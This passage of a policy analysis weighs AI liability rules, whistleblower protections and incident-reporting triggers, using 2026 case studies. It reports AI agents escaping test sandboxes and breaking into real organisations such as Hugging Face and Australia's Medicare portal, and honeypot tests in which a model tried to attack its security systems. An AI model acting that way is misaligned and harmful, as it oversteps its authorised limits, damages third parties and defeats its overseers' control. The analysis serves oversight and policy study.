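One way to move towards that rule is to hold developers negligent for failing to test. A shipping case, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), suggests how strict that duty could be. In March 1928, tugs towing coal barges up the east coast met a gale off New Jersey, and two barges sank. Radio forecasts had warned of the storm, but the tugs had no working receivers, and few tug companies supplied them. A federal appeals court held the tugs' owner liable anyway, reasoning that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

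By the same reasoning, a developer that skipped the virus trial couldn't excuse itself by showing that its competitors skipped it too. But victims would still have to prove that a reasonable company would have run the trial and that the trial would have revealed the danger. That would be hard to prove if nobody had thought to test for the capability.

Strict liability avoids the problem because the developer pays for the harm however careful it was. Courts already apply it to a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting. A developer that will pay either way gains nothing from ignorance, and testing may show it how to prevent the harm. The drawback is that developers would also pay for disasters that no reasonable precaution could have prevented, which might deter them from releasing useful models.

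Both rules give the developer reasons to test and fix its model, but not to tell the government or anyone else what it found. If the developer holds the model back, officials and rival developers may never hear of the capability. Opponents of immunity therefore need some other source of information, even if they get the liability rules they want.

### The AI LEAD Act

Senators Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, proposed a product-liability law for AI in September 2025. The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* would treat AI systems as products and let individuals, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General sue developers in federal court. A claimant would have to prove that one of the following caused the harm:

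1. The developer failed to take reasonable care in designing the system.
2. It failed to take reasonable care to provide adequate instructions or warnings.
3. The system did not live up to an express warranty.
4. The system was in a defective condition that made it unreasonably dangerous when someone used or misused it in a reasonably foreseeable way.

The last ground is strict liability, which would apply even if the developer had taken "all possible care". The bill also defines "design" to include testing and any "unexpected skills or behaviors" that appear in the system. The families of people killed by the virus could therefore argue that careless testing counts as careless design, and the developer would have trouble dismissing the model's skill at virology as an accident of training.

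The developer's knowledge would still matter. To prove a failure to warn, the families would have to show that the developer knew of the risk or should have foreseen it, given the science of the time. To prove careless design, they would usually have to identify a reasonable alternative, such as a stronger filter. Even under strict liability, they would have to show that misuse was reasonably foreseeable, and the virus result would be their best evidence. A developer that had never run the trial would be in a somewhat better position, although it could still be liable for a risk it should have foreseen.

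The developer would also argue that the attacker, not the model, caused the deaths. The bill's reference to foreseeable misuse weakens that argument but does not rule it out.

Durbin and Hawley's bill offers nothing in return for reporting. A court could consider whether the system complied with safety laws, but compliance would not defeat a claim. Developers could not use contracts or terms of service to waive users' rights or unreasonably limit liability. Like the other federal bills, it will lapse unless the current Congress passes it. A House Democrat has floated another draft bill that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

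### Inspectors

An inspector with a right to see test results doesn't need to offer the company anything in return. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed inspectors at American nuclear plants since the late 1970s, and they can see a problem develop before the operator reports it. An inspector at the AI developer could read the virus scores as soon as the graders returned them and pass them to the government, without changing the company's liability.

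Governor Newsom requested an expert study of AI policy before SB 53. In the resulting *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argue that developers alone cannot fully understand the risks of their models, and that society needs assessments from people without commercial ties to them. But most of the outside evaluation they discuss relies on access that developers choose to give. An inspector would need a legal right of entry, which SB 53 doesn't provide, and enough expertise to notice when a company has skipped a test it should have run.

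### What employees may report in California

Employees already have access to information about dangerous capabilities. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, risked losing nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to promise never to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind then signed an open letter. They complained that whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking, while the dangers they feared were not yet illegal. Employees therefore faced much the same legal gap as a company that discovers a dangerous capability.

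California's SB 53 partly closes the gap in protection for employees who report dangers when no law has been broken. It bars frontier developers from punishing a "covered employee", or using a contract to silence one, for disclosing a violation of the act's transparency rules or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk created by the developer's activities. The danger need not involve any violation of law, and the employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that it exists. The definition of catastrophic risk includes risks from developing or storing a model, so the danger can arise before release.

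A covered employee is responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That should include the biosecurity team that ran the virus trial. Its members could report the problem to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct it. The Attorney General may forward such reports to the federal government, so an employee's warning might reach federal biologists more easily than the developer's summary of internal risks.

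Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel, with monthly updates on what the company is doing about their reports. Officers and directors must see the reports and responses at least every quarter, unless the report accuses them personally. This makes it harder for a director to claim later that they were never told about a reported danger.

If the company fires the tester, the tester only has to show that the report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the firing. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired the tester anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. The court can issue temporary orders to protect the tester while the case continues, and can make the company pay the tester's legal fees if the tester wins.

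### The limits of SB 53's protection

The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) identifies several weaknesses in these rules. The most important is that a tester may warn the Attorney General about the virus finding, but the developer has no duty to report the same danger to Cal OES. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* observes that the Act relies on a vaguely defined group of employees to disclose catastrophic risks, instead of the company that created those risks.

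SB 53 protects only that group for reporting a danger that involves no violation. LawAI thinks the group probably includes most employees whose work relates to AI safety, but a court could limit it to a few members of the safety team. Other employees can still use California's older whistleblower law to report violations, such as a published safety summary that misstates the virus result.

Contractors and outside evaluators are unprotected, although developers often hire contractors for safety testing. If the specialists who graded the virus plans were consultants, they could lose their contracts for warning the state.

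The Act's high threshold for catastrophic risk also makes reporting hazardous, particularly because all the harm must come from a single incident. LawAI points out that a model that threatened hundreds of people through separate incidents might not qualify. New York's general whistleblower law, by contrast, covers significant harm to even one person.

An employee can use the anonymous channel in good faith, but SB 53 protects them from retaliation only if they also had reasonable cause for their belief. The company can probably work out who sent a report, especially if only a few people knew about the trial. If it retaliates, the state can impose a penalty of up to $10,000, although the employee's own lawsuit might cost the company much more. Employees who go to the press have no express protection, even when the danger is imminent.

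A report may also prompt no action. LawAI notes that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene if the developer has broken no law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over such risks.

### The federal whistleblower bill

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) in May with the support of two other Republicans and three Democrats. The bill has no 50-person threshold. It would protect someone who reports what they reasonably believe to be a violation of federal law, a security lapse that could let others steal advanced AI, or a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. It covers current and former employees and individual contractors, and lets them report to regulators, law enforcement, Congress or their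 own managers.

A worker who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor, and could go to federal court if the department had not decided the case within 180 days. Remedies would include reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and compensation. No contract could waive these rights or force the worker into arbitration first.

*Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) applies the bill to a case much like the virus finding. A routine internal evaluation shows that a new model can carry out devastating cyberattacks. Under competitive pressure, the company adds safeguards that its employees believe are easy to defeat, and misrepresents the test results in public. It is highly uncertain whether the company has broken the law. The legal position of an employee who tells a government agency is also highly uncertain, but the bill would protect that employee.

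Whistleblower laws can expose a developer that ignores a danger, but they are much less suited to passing on an early warning from a careful one. A developer that finds a dangerous capability and shelves the model has arguably responded appropriately, so an employee who told the government anyway might have no protection. Under SB 53, it is also unclear whether the developer's activities still pose a substantial danger once nobody can use the model.

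Existing federal law does not fill the gap. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act may protect staff of publicly traded companies who report securities fraud or a breach of the securities regulator's rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*. That could cover reporting a false assurance to investors about the virus result, but not reporting the result itself.

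In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In late September Grassley also tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. The original bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Negotiations on the defence bill were unfinished in mid-November, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). Either measure will lapse if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends.

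### What lawsuits and insiders miss

Supporters of immunity reply that victims rarely learn about a finding the company has kept to itself. Nobody can sue before an attack happens, and afterwards the victims' families must find out that the attacker used an AI model, and which one. In the earlier example, the filter was worth $120 million to a fully liable developer. If victims could trace only half of such attacks to the model, the filter would be worth $60 million, and the developer wouldn't pay $80 million for it. When victims can't identify the developer, deterrence weakens in the same way as it does under immunity, and strict liability doesn't fix this.

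Employees also see only part of what their company is doing. The tester knows the volunteers' scores but may not know whether executives have privately warned the government or decided to delay the release. A security engineer may know that the filter is weak but not what it is meant to block. Either might reasonably doubt that they have enough evidence to qualify for legal protection.

Money could persuade more people to speak up. Bullock and Arnold report that the Securities and Exchange Commission has awarded over $2.2 billion to more than 444 whistleblowers since 2012. But it pays these awards from penalties it collects from lawbreakers, and when a dangerous capability breaks no law, there is no penalty to share. Congress would have to fund the rewards another way, and Grassley's bill doesn't offer any rewards.

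Supporters of immunity can also cite the California policy report, in which Bommasani and colleagues found some evidence of low compliance with mandatory reporting in other fields, such as the reporting of adverse reactions to vaccines. They suggest that reporting systems may work better with safe harbours or other incentives. But they were discussing harmful events after deployment, and they do not say the incentive has to be immunity from victims' claims.

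The most serious reply is that damages are paid only after the catastrophe and may exceed what the company can pay. If the virus caused $500 billion in losses and the developer could pay only $8 billion, a filter that reduced the risk by 1.5 percentage points would be worth $7.5 billion to the public but only $120 million to the developer, which would refuse to spend $200 million on it. The AI LEAD Act would let victims of an insolvent developer sue a company that had deployed the model, but few such companies could cover those losses either. Compulsory insurance would help up to the amount insurers were willing to cover.

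Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, has proposed that courts award punitive damages in smaller cases where the same conduct could have caused a disaster too large for anyone to compensate. The developer would then pay for the larger risk while it still had the money, though only if a smaller accident came first. A safe harbour from punitive damages would prevent courts from doing this to any developer that qualified, which is a reason to be wary of even the narrowest form of immunity.

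The limit on what a company can pay also weakens the case for immunity. A developer gains nothing from being excused damages it could never have paid, so a safe harbour that waives the other $492 billion gives it no extra reason to report. For disasters on that scale, a developer's incentives are too weak with or without immunity, and the public depends more on someone having the information and the power to stop a release.

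## What should count as a reportable capability

The rival proposals disagree first about the trigger, the fact or event that starts a duty to report. Lawmakers have five main options. They can require a report only after harm, after a loss of control or after a near miss. Or they can require developers to report a dangerous capability in itself, defined either in law or by the thresholds in each developer's own safety framework.

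### Five triggers compared

| Trigger | What it covers | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Deaths, injuries or damage that somebody has traced to a model | Every danger before the first victim |
| Loss of control | A model that acts outside its developer's control, as in the Hugging Face attack | A model that obediently helps a malicious user |
| Near miss | A failed attempt, such as an order that a DNA supplier refuses | Dangers that nobody has yet tried to exploit |
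| Capability defined in law | The virus finding, even if the developer shelves the model | Dangers that legislators did not foresee, and models that nobody has tested |
| Threshold in the developer's framework | Test results above a line that the developer has drawn | Anything below that line, and any danger the developer left out |

Harm is the easiest reporting trigger to enforce, because officials can confirm that people have died without agreeing on what a model can do. A near miss shows that a real person tried to do something dangerous, which no test can show. But a DNA supplier that refuses an order usually can't tell whether the customer used a model, so the developer may never hear of the attempt.

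A legal definition applies the same threshold to every developer, but it has to rely on words such as "materially" and "serious", which leave room for argument about any particular result. A developer can set a more exact threshold for itself because it writes the threshold around tests it already runs. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists two capabilities, either of which would put a model at the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity: finding unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems and writing working exploits for them without human help, or devising and carrying out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

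However, companies can change their own thresholds, and rivals may set different ones. A threshold can also be too high. GPT-6 Astra, the first model that OpenAI designated Critical, took no part in the attack on Hugging Face, so a reporting duty that began at Critical would not have covered any of the models that did.

### The virus finding under four sets of rules

| Rules | Must the developer promptly report the finding itself to a government? | Reason |
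|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (in force) | No | Nobody has stolen the model's weights or suffered harm, the developer has not lost control, and the model has deceived nobody |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice (in force) | No | A serious incident needs an outcome such as a death; the result reaches the AI Office in a model report only if a signatory releases the model in the EU |
| AI Incident Reporting Act, H.R. 9477 (proposed) | Yes, within seven days, if Commerce has designated the model | The model could give material help with a biological weapon to people who otherwise lack the ability, and the weapons category covers test results |
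| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 (proposed, as introduced) | No | The bill covers theft of weights and loss of control even without injury, but the virus test involved neither |

If an intruder copied the model's weights the night after the trial, the FRONTIER Act would require a report within 72 hours, while SB 53 would still require nothing until someone was hurt. The U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act requires the report to give the date, the reason the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model, plus anything the regulations add. Unless the regulations required more, the developer could report the theft without mentioning that the stolen model can plan a virus. Moran's bill would make both the theft and the capability reportable.

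### Results that testers elicit on purpose

Testers can provoke behaviour that a model would rarely or never show in ordinary use, so reporting laws sometimes exclude behaviour provoked this way. SB 53 (reproduced by AGORA) includes this exclusion only in its deception category, and the FRONTIER Act copies it in its own deception category.

The U.S. House text of Moran's bill likewise exempts only evasive behaviour, and only if the model is not in production and the behaviour does not indicate how the model would act in production.

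Those conditions could determine whether OpenAI would have to report some of its own test results. After the Hugging Face attack, the company built simulated "honeypots", which tempted a model to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its assigned task. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol attempted this in 56% of the tests when it ran without production safeguards, and that Astra never did. SB 53 would exclude the Sol result because OpenAI designed the test to elicit it. The exclusion in Moran's bill might not apply, since Sol was already on the market and agents had attacked a real company in similar circumstances. OpenAI could reply that the copy it tested was not serving customers. It also cautions that the figures do not describe normal use.

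The weapons and cyber categories have no such exclusion and don't need one. A model that lies when testers push it to lie may otherwise be honest, but a model that writes an expert plan for a virus in a test can write one for an attacker. Testers often switch off safeguards that an ordinary customer would face, so the result may overstate the immediate danger. The report should therefore state the test conditions, but it should still include the result, because an attacker might steal the model or get past the safeguards.

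Two other categories are less clear about which test evidence counts. The one on automated AI research requires evidence of what the model can do "when unprompted". Researchers normally measure this ability by giving the model a research task, so a literal reading would exclude most of their results. The category on model weights covers attempts at unauthorised transfer "outside of a testing environment", which could refer either to where the model makes the attempt or to where the weights would end up.

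### What counts as knowing

SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report an incident after "discovering" it. The FRONTIER Act would allow 72 hours from when a developer "learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief". Moran's proposal would allow seven days from when a developer "knows, or reasonably believes" that something reportable has occurred.

The two federal standards sound alike but treat a developer in denial differently. If the graders return alarming scores and the executives persuade themselves that the trial was a fluke, the developer has learned facts that would convince a reasonable person, but under Moran's wording it could argue that it never held the belief. A court might reject that argument, and would probably attribute the head of biosecurity's belief to the company, since companies act through their employees. Congress could avoid the dispute by using the FRONTIER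 Act's wording for capabilities.

Outside testers and developers can also disagree in good faith. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who tests chatbots for AI companies, said that one chatbot had described how to alter a known pathogen so that it resisted treatment. The company then added safeguards that he considered insufficient, according to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026), which relays a New York Times investigation. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic say that such answers reflect public information and do not enable real-world harm. A company that sincerely believes this may not think it has anything to report, even after an expert has warned it.

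### When Astra's clock would have started

Suppose Moran's bill had been law in August 2026 and Commerce had designated Astra. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it had concluded the previous night, based on tests over the past few days and expert assessments, that it could not rule out the Critical level. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still called the evidence "preliminary". On 1 September OpenAI wrote that it now believed Astra met the threshold.

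OpenAI had gathered more evidence in between. Astra got a perfect score on a benchmark for writing exploits, but it might have seen the answers in training, so OpenAI built a new version of the benchmark from 20 recently disclosed flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In another assessment, it broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the host computer.

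| Possible start of the clock | What OpenAI had by then | Report due |
|---|---|---|
| The first days of August | Results indicating a significant advance in hacking skill | Before 13 August |
| 6 August | A conclusion that it could not rule out Critical | 13 August |
| The day of the successful browser attack, which OpenAI does not date | A working attack on a hardened system | Seven days later |
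| 1 September | A stated belief that Astra met the Critical threshold | 8 September |

The last date would make the duty nearly useless as an early warning. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, according to its *Safety overview* (2026), so the report could have arrived five days after the release began.

The bill's wording favours 6 August or earlier, because it covers capabilities that "could" materially help serious cyberattacks, even if the model hasn't reached OpenAI's Critical level. OpenAI could object that failing to rule out a capability is not the same as believing the model has it. But the company was unsure only about Critical, its own very demanding threshold, and it had already treated earlier models as "High", the level below. It probably believed well before September that Astra could give attackers material help. On that reading, some of the earlier models may have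 been reportable too.

OpenAI told the public within a day, said it would work with government agencies on testing, and delayed parts of the release, so the bill would have added little in this case. It might even have made the company less frank, because a lawyer who knew that writing "cannot rule out" would trigger a seven-day deadline might have advised against it.

### What trials of uplift can measure

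A developer can demonstrate a hacking capability by letting the model break into a test system. It can't ethically test whether a model helps people make a dangerous virus by having volunteers try to make one, so researchers use harmless substitutes.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in the summer of 2025 in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks that together model the steps for making a virus. The participants received no instruction and had to work out which materials to use. The researchers randomly gave 77 of them access to leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. The other 76 had only the internet. Staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each came from.

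Four people with access to AI models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus, compared with five people without access (6.6%). But METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that one of the available models, OpenAI's o3, had outperformed 94% of virology experts on laboratory troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

The result does not show that the models were useless, because so few people finished that the trial could detect only very large effects. The researchers had planned for success rates of 40.4% with models and 18.8% without. They calculated that if model access had doubled the odds of completing the sequence, the trial would have had about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

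Other measures leaned towards a benefit. People with models did better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, against 55.3%) and had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. A later analysis pooling all five tasks estimated that model access made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range runs from about a quarter less likely to more than two and a half times as likely. A developer with these results could truthfully report either that it had found no significant uplift or that it could not rule out a doubling of the chance of success.

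Expert opinion wouldn't have settled the matter. Before the trial's results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 forecasters with strong records and 47 specialists in biosecurity and virology for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Hong and colleagues give the forecasts as 27% success with models and 12% without. A developer that had consulted these people would have had good grounds to believe in substantial uplift, and the trial would then have weakened those grounds.

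Tests done on computers give much higher figures. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that novices using models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices using only the internet (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The virus finding also comes from a test done on a computer, so it is better evidence of the model's knowledge than of what a novice could make with its help.

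The laboratory result is also becoming out of date. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and the RAND Corporation later analysed the participants' chats and found that the models often gave incorrect advice, according to a digest by Homeland Security News Wire. If bad advice held participants back as well as poor laboratory technique did, more accurate models could help them more. By June 2026 the leading models matched or exceeded human experts on the tasks in *ABC-Bench* (2026), which combine biology with software and include work with a laboratory robot. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their trial as an estimate of worst-case risk.

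Newer trials have not settled the question. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) described a small trial that compared novices' plans for reconstructing a virus when they used Beam, the company's new model, or Kimi K3, an existing one. The result was not statistically significant and included a large outlier. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help, but comparing two models can't show that by itself, because both might help equally. The company's own laboratory trials were still at an early stage.

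Reflection's choice of comparison also exposes a gap in Moran's bill. The weapons category covers uplift to people who "would not otherwise possess such capabilities". If an existing model already helps people plan a virus, the developer of the next one could argue that those people already possess the capability, so it has nothing to report. SB 53 avoids this by excluding information only when people can get it from a source other than an AI model. Moran's bill needs a similar rule, or developers could stop having to report the capability just as it became common.

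### The incentive not to look

Any reporting duty that depends on what a developer knows gives it a reason not to test. Under Moran's bill, a developer that never runs the virus trial has no result to report. The risk of being sued for careless testing may encourage developers to test properly, but victims can sue only after they have been harmed.

A developer can also run a test that is unlikely to find anything. It might recruit ten volunteers, leave the safeguards on and give no training in using the model, then truthfully record no significant effect. Even carefully designed studies may underestimate a model. Zhang found that models working alone often outscored novices using them, so the novices were not drawing on everything the models could do. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more than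 novices, because they ask better questions and can judge the answers.

A duty to test is the most direct remedy. The Toxic Substances Control Act offers a precedent. It makes companies report substantial risks from their chemicals, and it also lets the EPA require them to test those chemicals. But before Congress amended the Act in 2016, the agency generally had to find first that a chemical might present an unreasonable risk, or that large quantities of it were reaching people or the environment. A regulator that needs evidence of danger before it can require a test will struggle to get tests of products that nobody has examined. An AI law should therefore require tests of every model above a computing threshold, whether or not anyone suspects a problem.

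Europe already requires providers of the most powerful models to evaluate them. The FRONTIER Act would make large developers assess whether each frontier model has a capability that could pose a catastrophic risk, and a new official in the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for their frameworks. Moran's bill includes the duty to report capabilities but no duty to test for them, so the two bills would work better together.

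The tests would have to be practical. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial took eight weeks, and both OpenAI and Anthropic released new models before it ended. Making developers repeat that trial before every release would delay most models for little benefit. A regulator could instead require quick computer-based tests of every model, with the safeguards off and skilled people using it, and reserve laboratory trials for models that show a marked advance. The Institute for Security and Technology objects that the federal framework it reviewed would have CAISI, the government's testing centre, write the tests with the firms it measures.

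Outside evaluators make reporting depend less on what the developer chooses to believe. Under the FRONTIER Act, an auditor at one of the largest companies would file a report based on its own judgement, even if executives disagreed. The Commerce official could also order an extra assessment to reproduce or validate an earlier finding, which would be a useful check on a developer that declared its model safe after a small trial. But smaller frontier developers would have no such auditor.

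A third remedy is to make developers report inconclusive results. Moran's bill accepts reports with incomplete facts, but only once the developer knows or reasonably believes that it has something reportable. Congress could also require a short notice whenever a required test can't rule out a specified level of uplift, such as a doubling. The laboratory trial would require a notice, since its interval runs up to 2.62. Developers would also no longer benefit from running a weak test, because smaller trials usually produce wider intervals. To avoid sending a notice, a developer would have to run a trial large enough to show that its model adds little.

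### Missed reports and weak ones

A lower trigger brings in more false alarms. Let *h* be the chance that a suspected capability is real, *V* the value to the public of an early warning if it is, and *k* the cost of handling a false alarm. A report is then worth requiring when

*hV > (1 − h)k*.

If a false alarm costs $1 million in staff time and delay, and an early warning is worth $100 million, officials should want the report even when there is only a 1% chance that the danger is real. These figures are invented, but a warning about a biological weapon could easily be worth far more than $100 million.

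Whether officials get the flood of reports that critics fear depends on what developers have to report. Agents misbehave often, but capability tests happen roughly once per model. Suppose developers train 40 covered models a year, and four of them really double a novice's odds of making a virus. If developers had to report only statistically significant results, and every trial had the 36% chance of detection that Hong and colleagues calculated, officials would hear about one or two of the four. If developers had to send a notice whenever they couldn't rule out a doubling, officials would hear about nearly all of them and would receive at most 40 notices a year, less than one a week.

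Officials could easily read 40 notices but would find it harder to tell them apart. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their precautions because they could no longer rule out their models helping people with little scientific background make biological weapons, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. If the notice for every new model says only that the developer can't rule this out, officials will stop paying attention. Each notice should therefore give the estimate and its interval, the comparison group, the state of the safeguards and the change since the developer's previous model.

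A full report could follow when the evidence becomes strong. If the threshold were a doubling, Zhang's result would require a full report because even the low end of its interval is above two, while the laboratory trial would require only a notice. Regulators would need separate thresholds for computer and laboratory tests, since answering four times as many questions correctly doesn't make someone four times as likely to produce a virus.

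For hacking, a developer could owe a notice when it can't rule out that a model has reached the developer's own highest threshold, and a full report when the model breaks into a hardened system, since a single successful attack can prove the capability. Both should be due within seven days or before release, whichever comes first. OpenAI would then have owed Commerce a notice about Astra by 13 August and a full report before customers began using the model on 3 September.

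## Do developers stay silent without protection? The incidents of 2026

Use protection and safe harbours both assume that fear of legal consequences keeps developers silent. Nobody outside the companies can count undisclosed capability discoveries, so they can't be used to test that assumption, but the breaches of 2026 offer a partial test. Several developers were testing AI agents that broke into other organisations' computers. Each developer had to decide whom to tell and when, without statutory immunity for the breaches.

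### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents were inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and reported it to law enforcement. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) made the attack public on 16 July, when the company still did not know who was responsible.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* gives the company's side of the chronology. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity by agents inside OpenAI's research systems. On 20 July staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company, and called Hugging Face. Hugging Face's investigators had already found the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI (2026) announced its models' role on 21 July, before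 it had finished investigating, saying it wanted to help defenders understand what had happened.

*OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, a Tom's Hardware article relaying a Wall Street Journal report, counts the ten days from the attack. According to OpenAI's own dates, the company told Hugging Face one day after the first alert.

Whether OpenAI should have known sooner is disputed. The California Attorney General's November *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company "ignored or missed" signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped. Mission Local reports that OpenAI has acknowledged detecting irregular activity as early as May.

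The date on which OpenAI learned of the attack comes largely from the company's own account, because the outside review could not establish it. OpenAI had asked METR and another research group, Redwood Research, to examine only a limited period, which was 7 to 13 July according to Fortune (2026) and 26 June to 13 July according to Mission Local. The reviewers also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI had investigated the incident.

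### Anthropic's three organisations

Anthropic began looking for similar incidents on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that staff reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation. In the tests, the models were instructed to break into fictional targets and told that they had no internet access. They did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the test environment.

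The earliest incident dated from April. Anthropic identified all three on Friday 24 July and began notifying the organisations the following Monday. It reached two, neither of which had noticed anything. It published its findings on 30 July, while still trying to reach the third.

Anthropic's disclosure is the best evidence that a developer will report a breach without legal protection. No victim had complained, and Anthropic could probably have kept quiet for some time. But OpenAI had gone first, so Anthropic no longer risked the attention that the first company to admit such a breach would receive. Going second also let Anthropic be candid while contrasting its incidents with OpenAI's in its post, mostly to its own advantage. For instance, OpenAI's models had exploited an unknown flaw to get out, while Anthropic's had used an open connection.

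The post records notices to Irregular, the victims, and the operators of a software registry that one model had misused. It does not mention any government.

### The Australian Medicare portal

On 18 June an unreleased OpenAI model gained access to non-public statistics held by Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. OpenAI found out in August, while reviewing past training incidents after the Hugging Face attack. It told the government on 10 September by emailing a publicly available address, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public in late September. OpenAI says the model saw no personal health records.

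Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, explained the delay to a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before it spoke to those affected, and had since learned that it is better to tell people even when it has only partial information. He agreed that the breach might never have become known without OpenAI's email.

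That explanation cites uncertainty rather than legal risk, but a company whose lawyers had advised it to wait would be unlikely to tell a parliament so. The two motives are also hard to separate, since one reason to establish the facts first is to avoid admitting too much. A deadline that allows incomplete first reports, like the one in Moran's bill, would address the delay whichever motive caused it.

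### Meta, Google and breaches that others revealed

Meta disclosed in August that its agents had also broken into outside systems. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) and Mission Local both mention the breach, but neither says when it happened or when Meta discovered it. In September, Google confirmed an incident of its own after a press report. Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident* counts Google among the companies that came forward, but Google was responding to journalists.

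Outsiders revealed some breaches before the developers did. On 4 August, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's testing, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recounts. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI to a previously undisclosed incident in May in which agents had hijacked a German website.

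KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* warned in July that silence from Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and xAI did not mean they had had no incidents. Within about two months, two of the four companies had confirmed incidents.

### How long each step took

The table covers the three cases with the fullest dates. Where a source gives only a month, the delay is a range.

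| | Hugging Face (OpenAI) | Three organisations (Anthropic) | Medicare portal (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach | 11–13 July | Earliest in April | 18 June |
| Developer learned | 20 July, after an alert on 19 July | 24 July | August |
| Developer told the victim | 20 July | 27 July, reaching two of the three | 10 September |
| Authorities told | By the victim, by 16 July; by OpenAI, by late July | None mentioned in Anthropic's post | 10 September (the victim was a government body) |
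| Public learned | 16 July of the attack, 21 July of OpenAI's role | 30 July | Late September |
| Who spoke first in public | Hugging Face | Anthropic | Australia's prime minister |
| **Breach to developer learning** | 9 days | 85 to 114 days for the earliest | 44 to 74 days |
| **Learning to telling the victim** | Same day | 3 days | 10 to 40 days |
| **Learning to the public knowing** | 1 day | 6 days | More than 3 weeks |

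In all three cases, the developer took longer to discover the breach than to tell the victim once it knew. Legal protection could shorten only the second delay, because a company can't report a breach it hasn't noticed. Developers would need better monitoring to shorten the first. Even in the Medicare case, where OpenAI waited longest, at least 44 of the 84 days between the breach and the email passed before the company knew.

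OpenAI said in the autumn that it was spending more than $500,000 a day to have its models review records of possible incidents for old breaches, and that it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide. Two days at that rate cost as much as SB 53's maximum penalty for a single failure to report, and OpenAI has extended the search back to November 2025. Because the search has cost far more than that penalty, reputation, pressure from governments and concern for the victims seem likelier motives than avoiding a fine.

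### Whose intent counts when an agent breaks in

These breaches are much closer to crimes than the virus finding is. Nobody broke the law in the virus trial, but in July agents entered computers without permission and copied private data, which would have been a crime if a person had done it deliberately. If OpenAI's test environment had contained the agents, the same hacking ability would have produced only a benchmark score.

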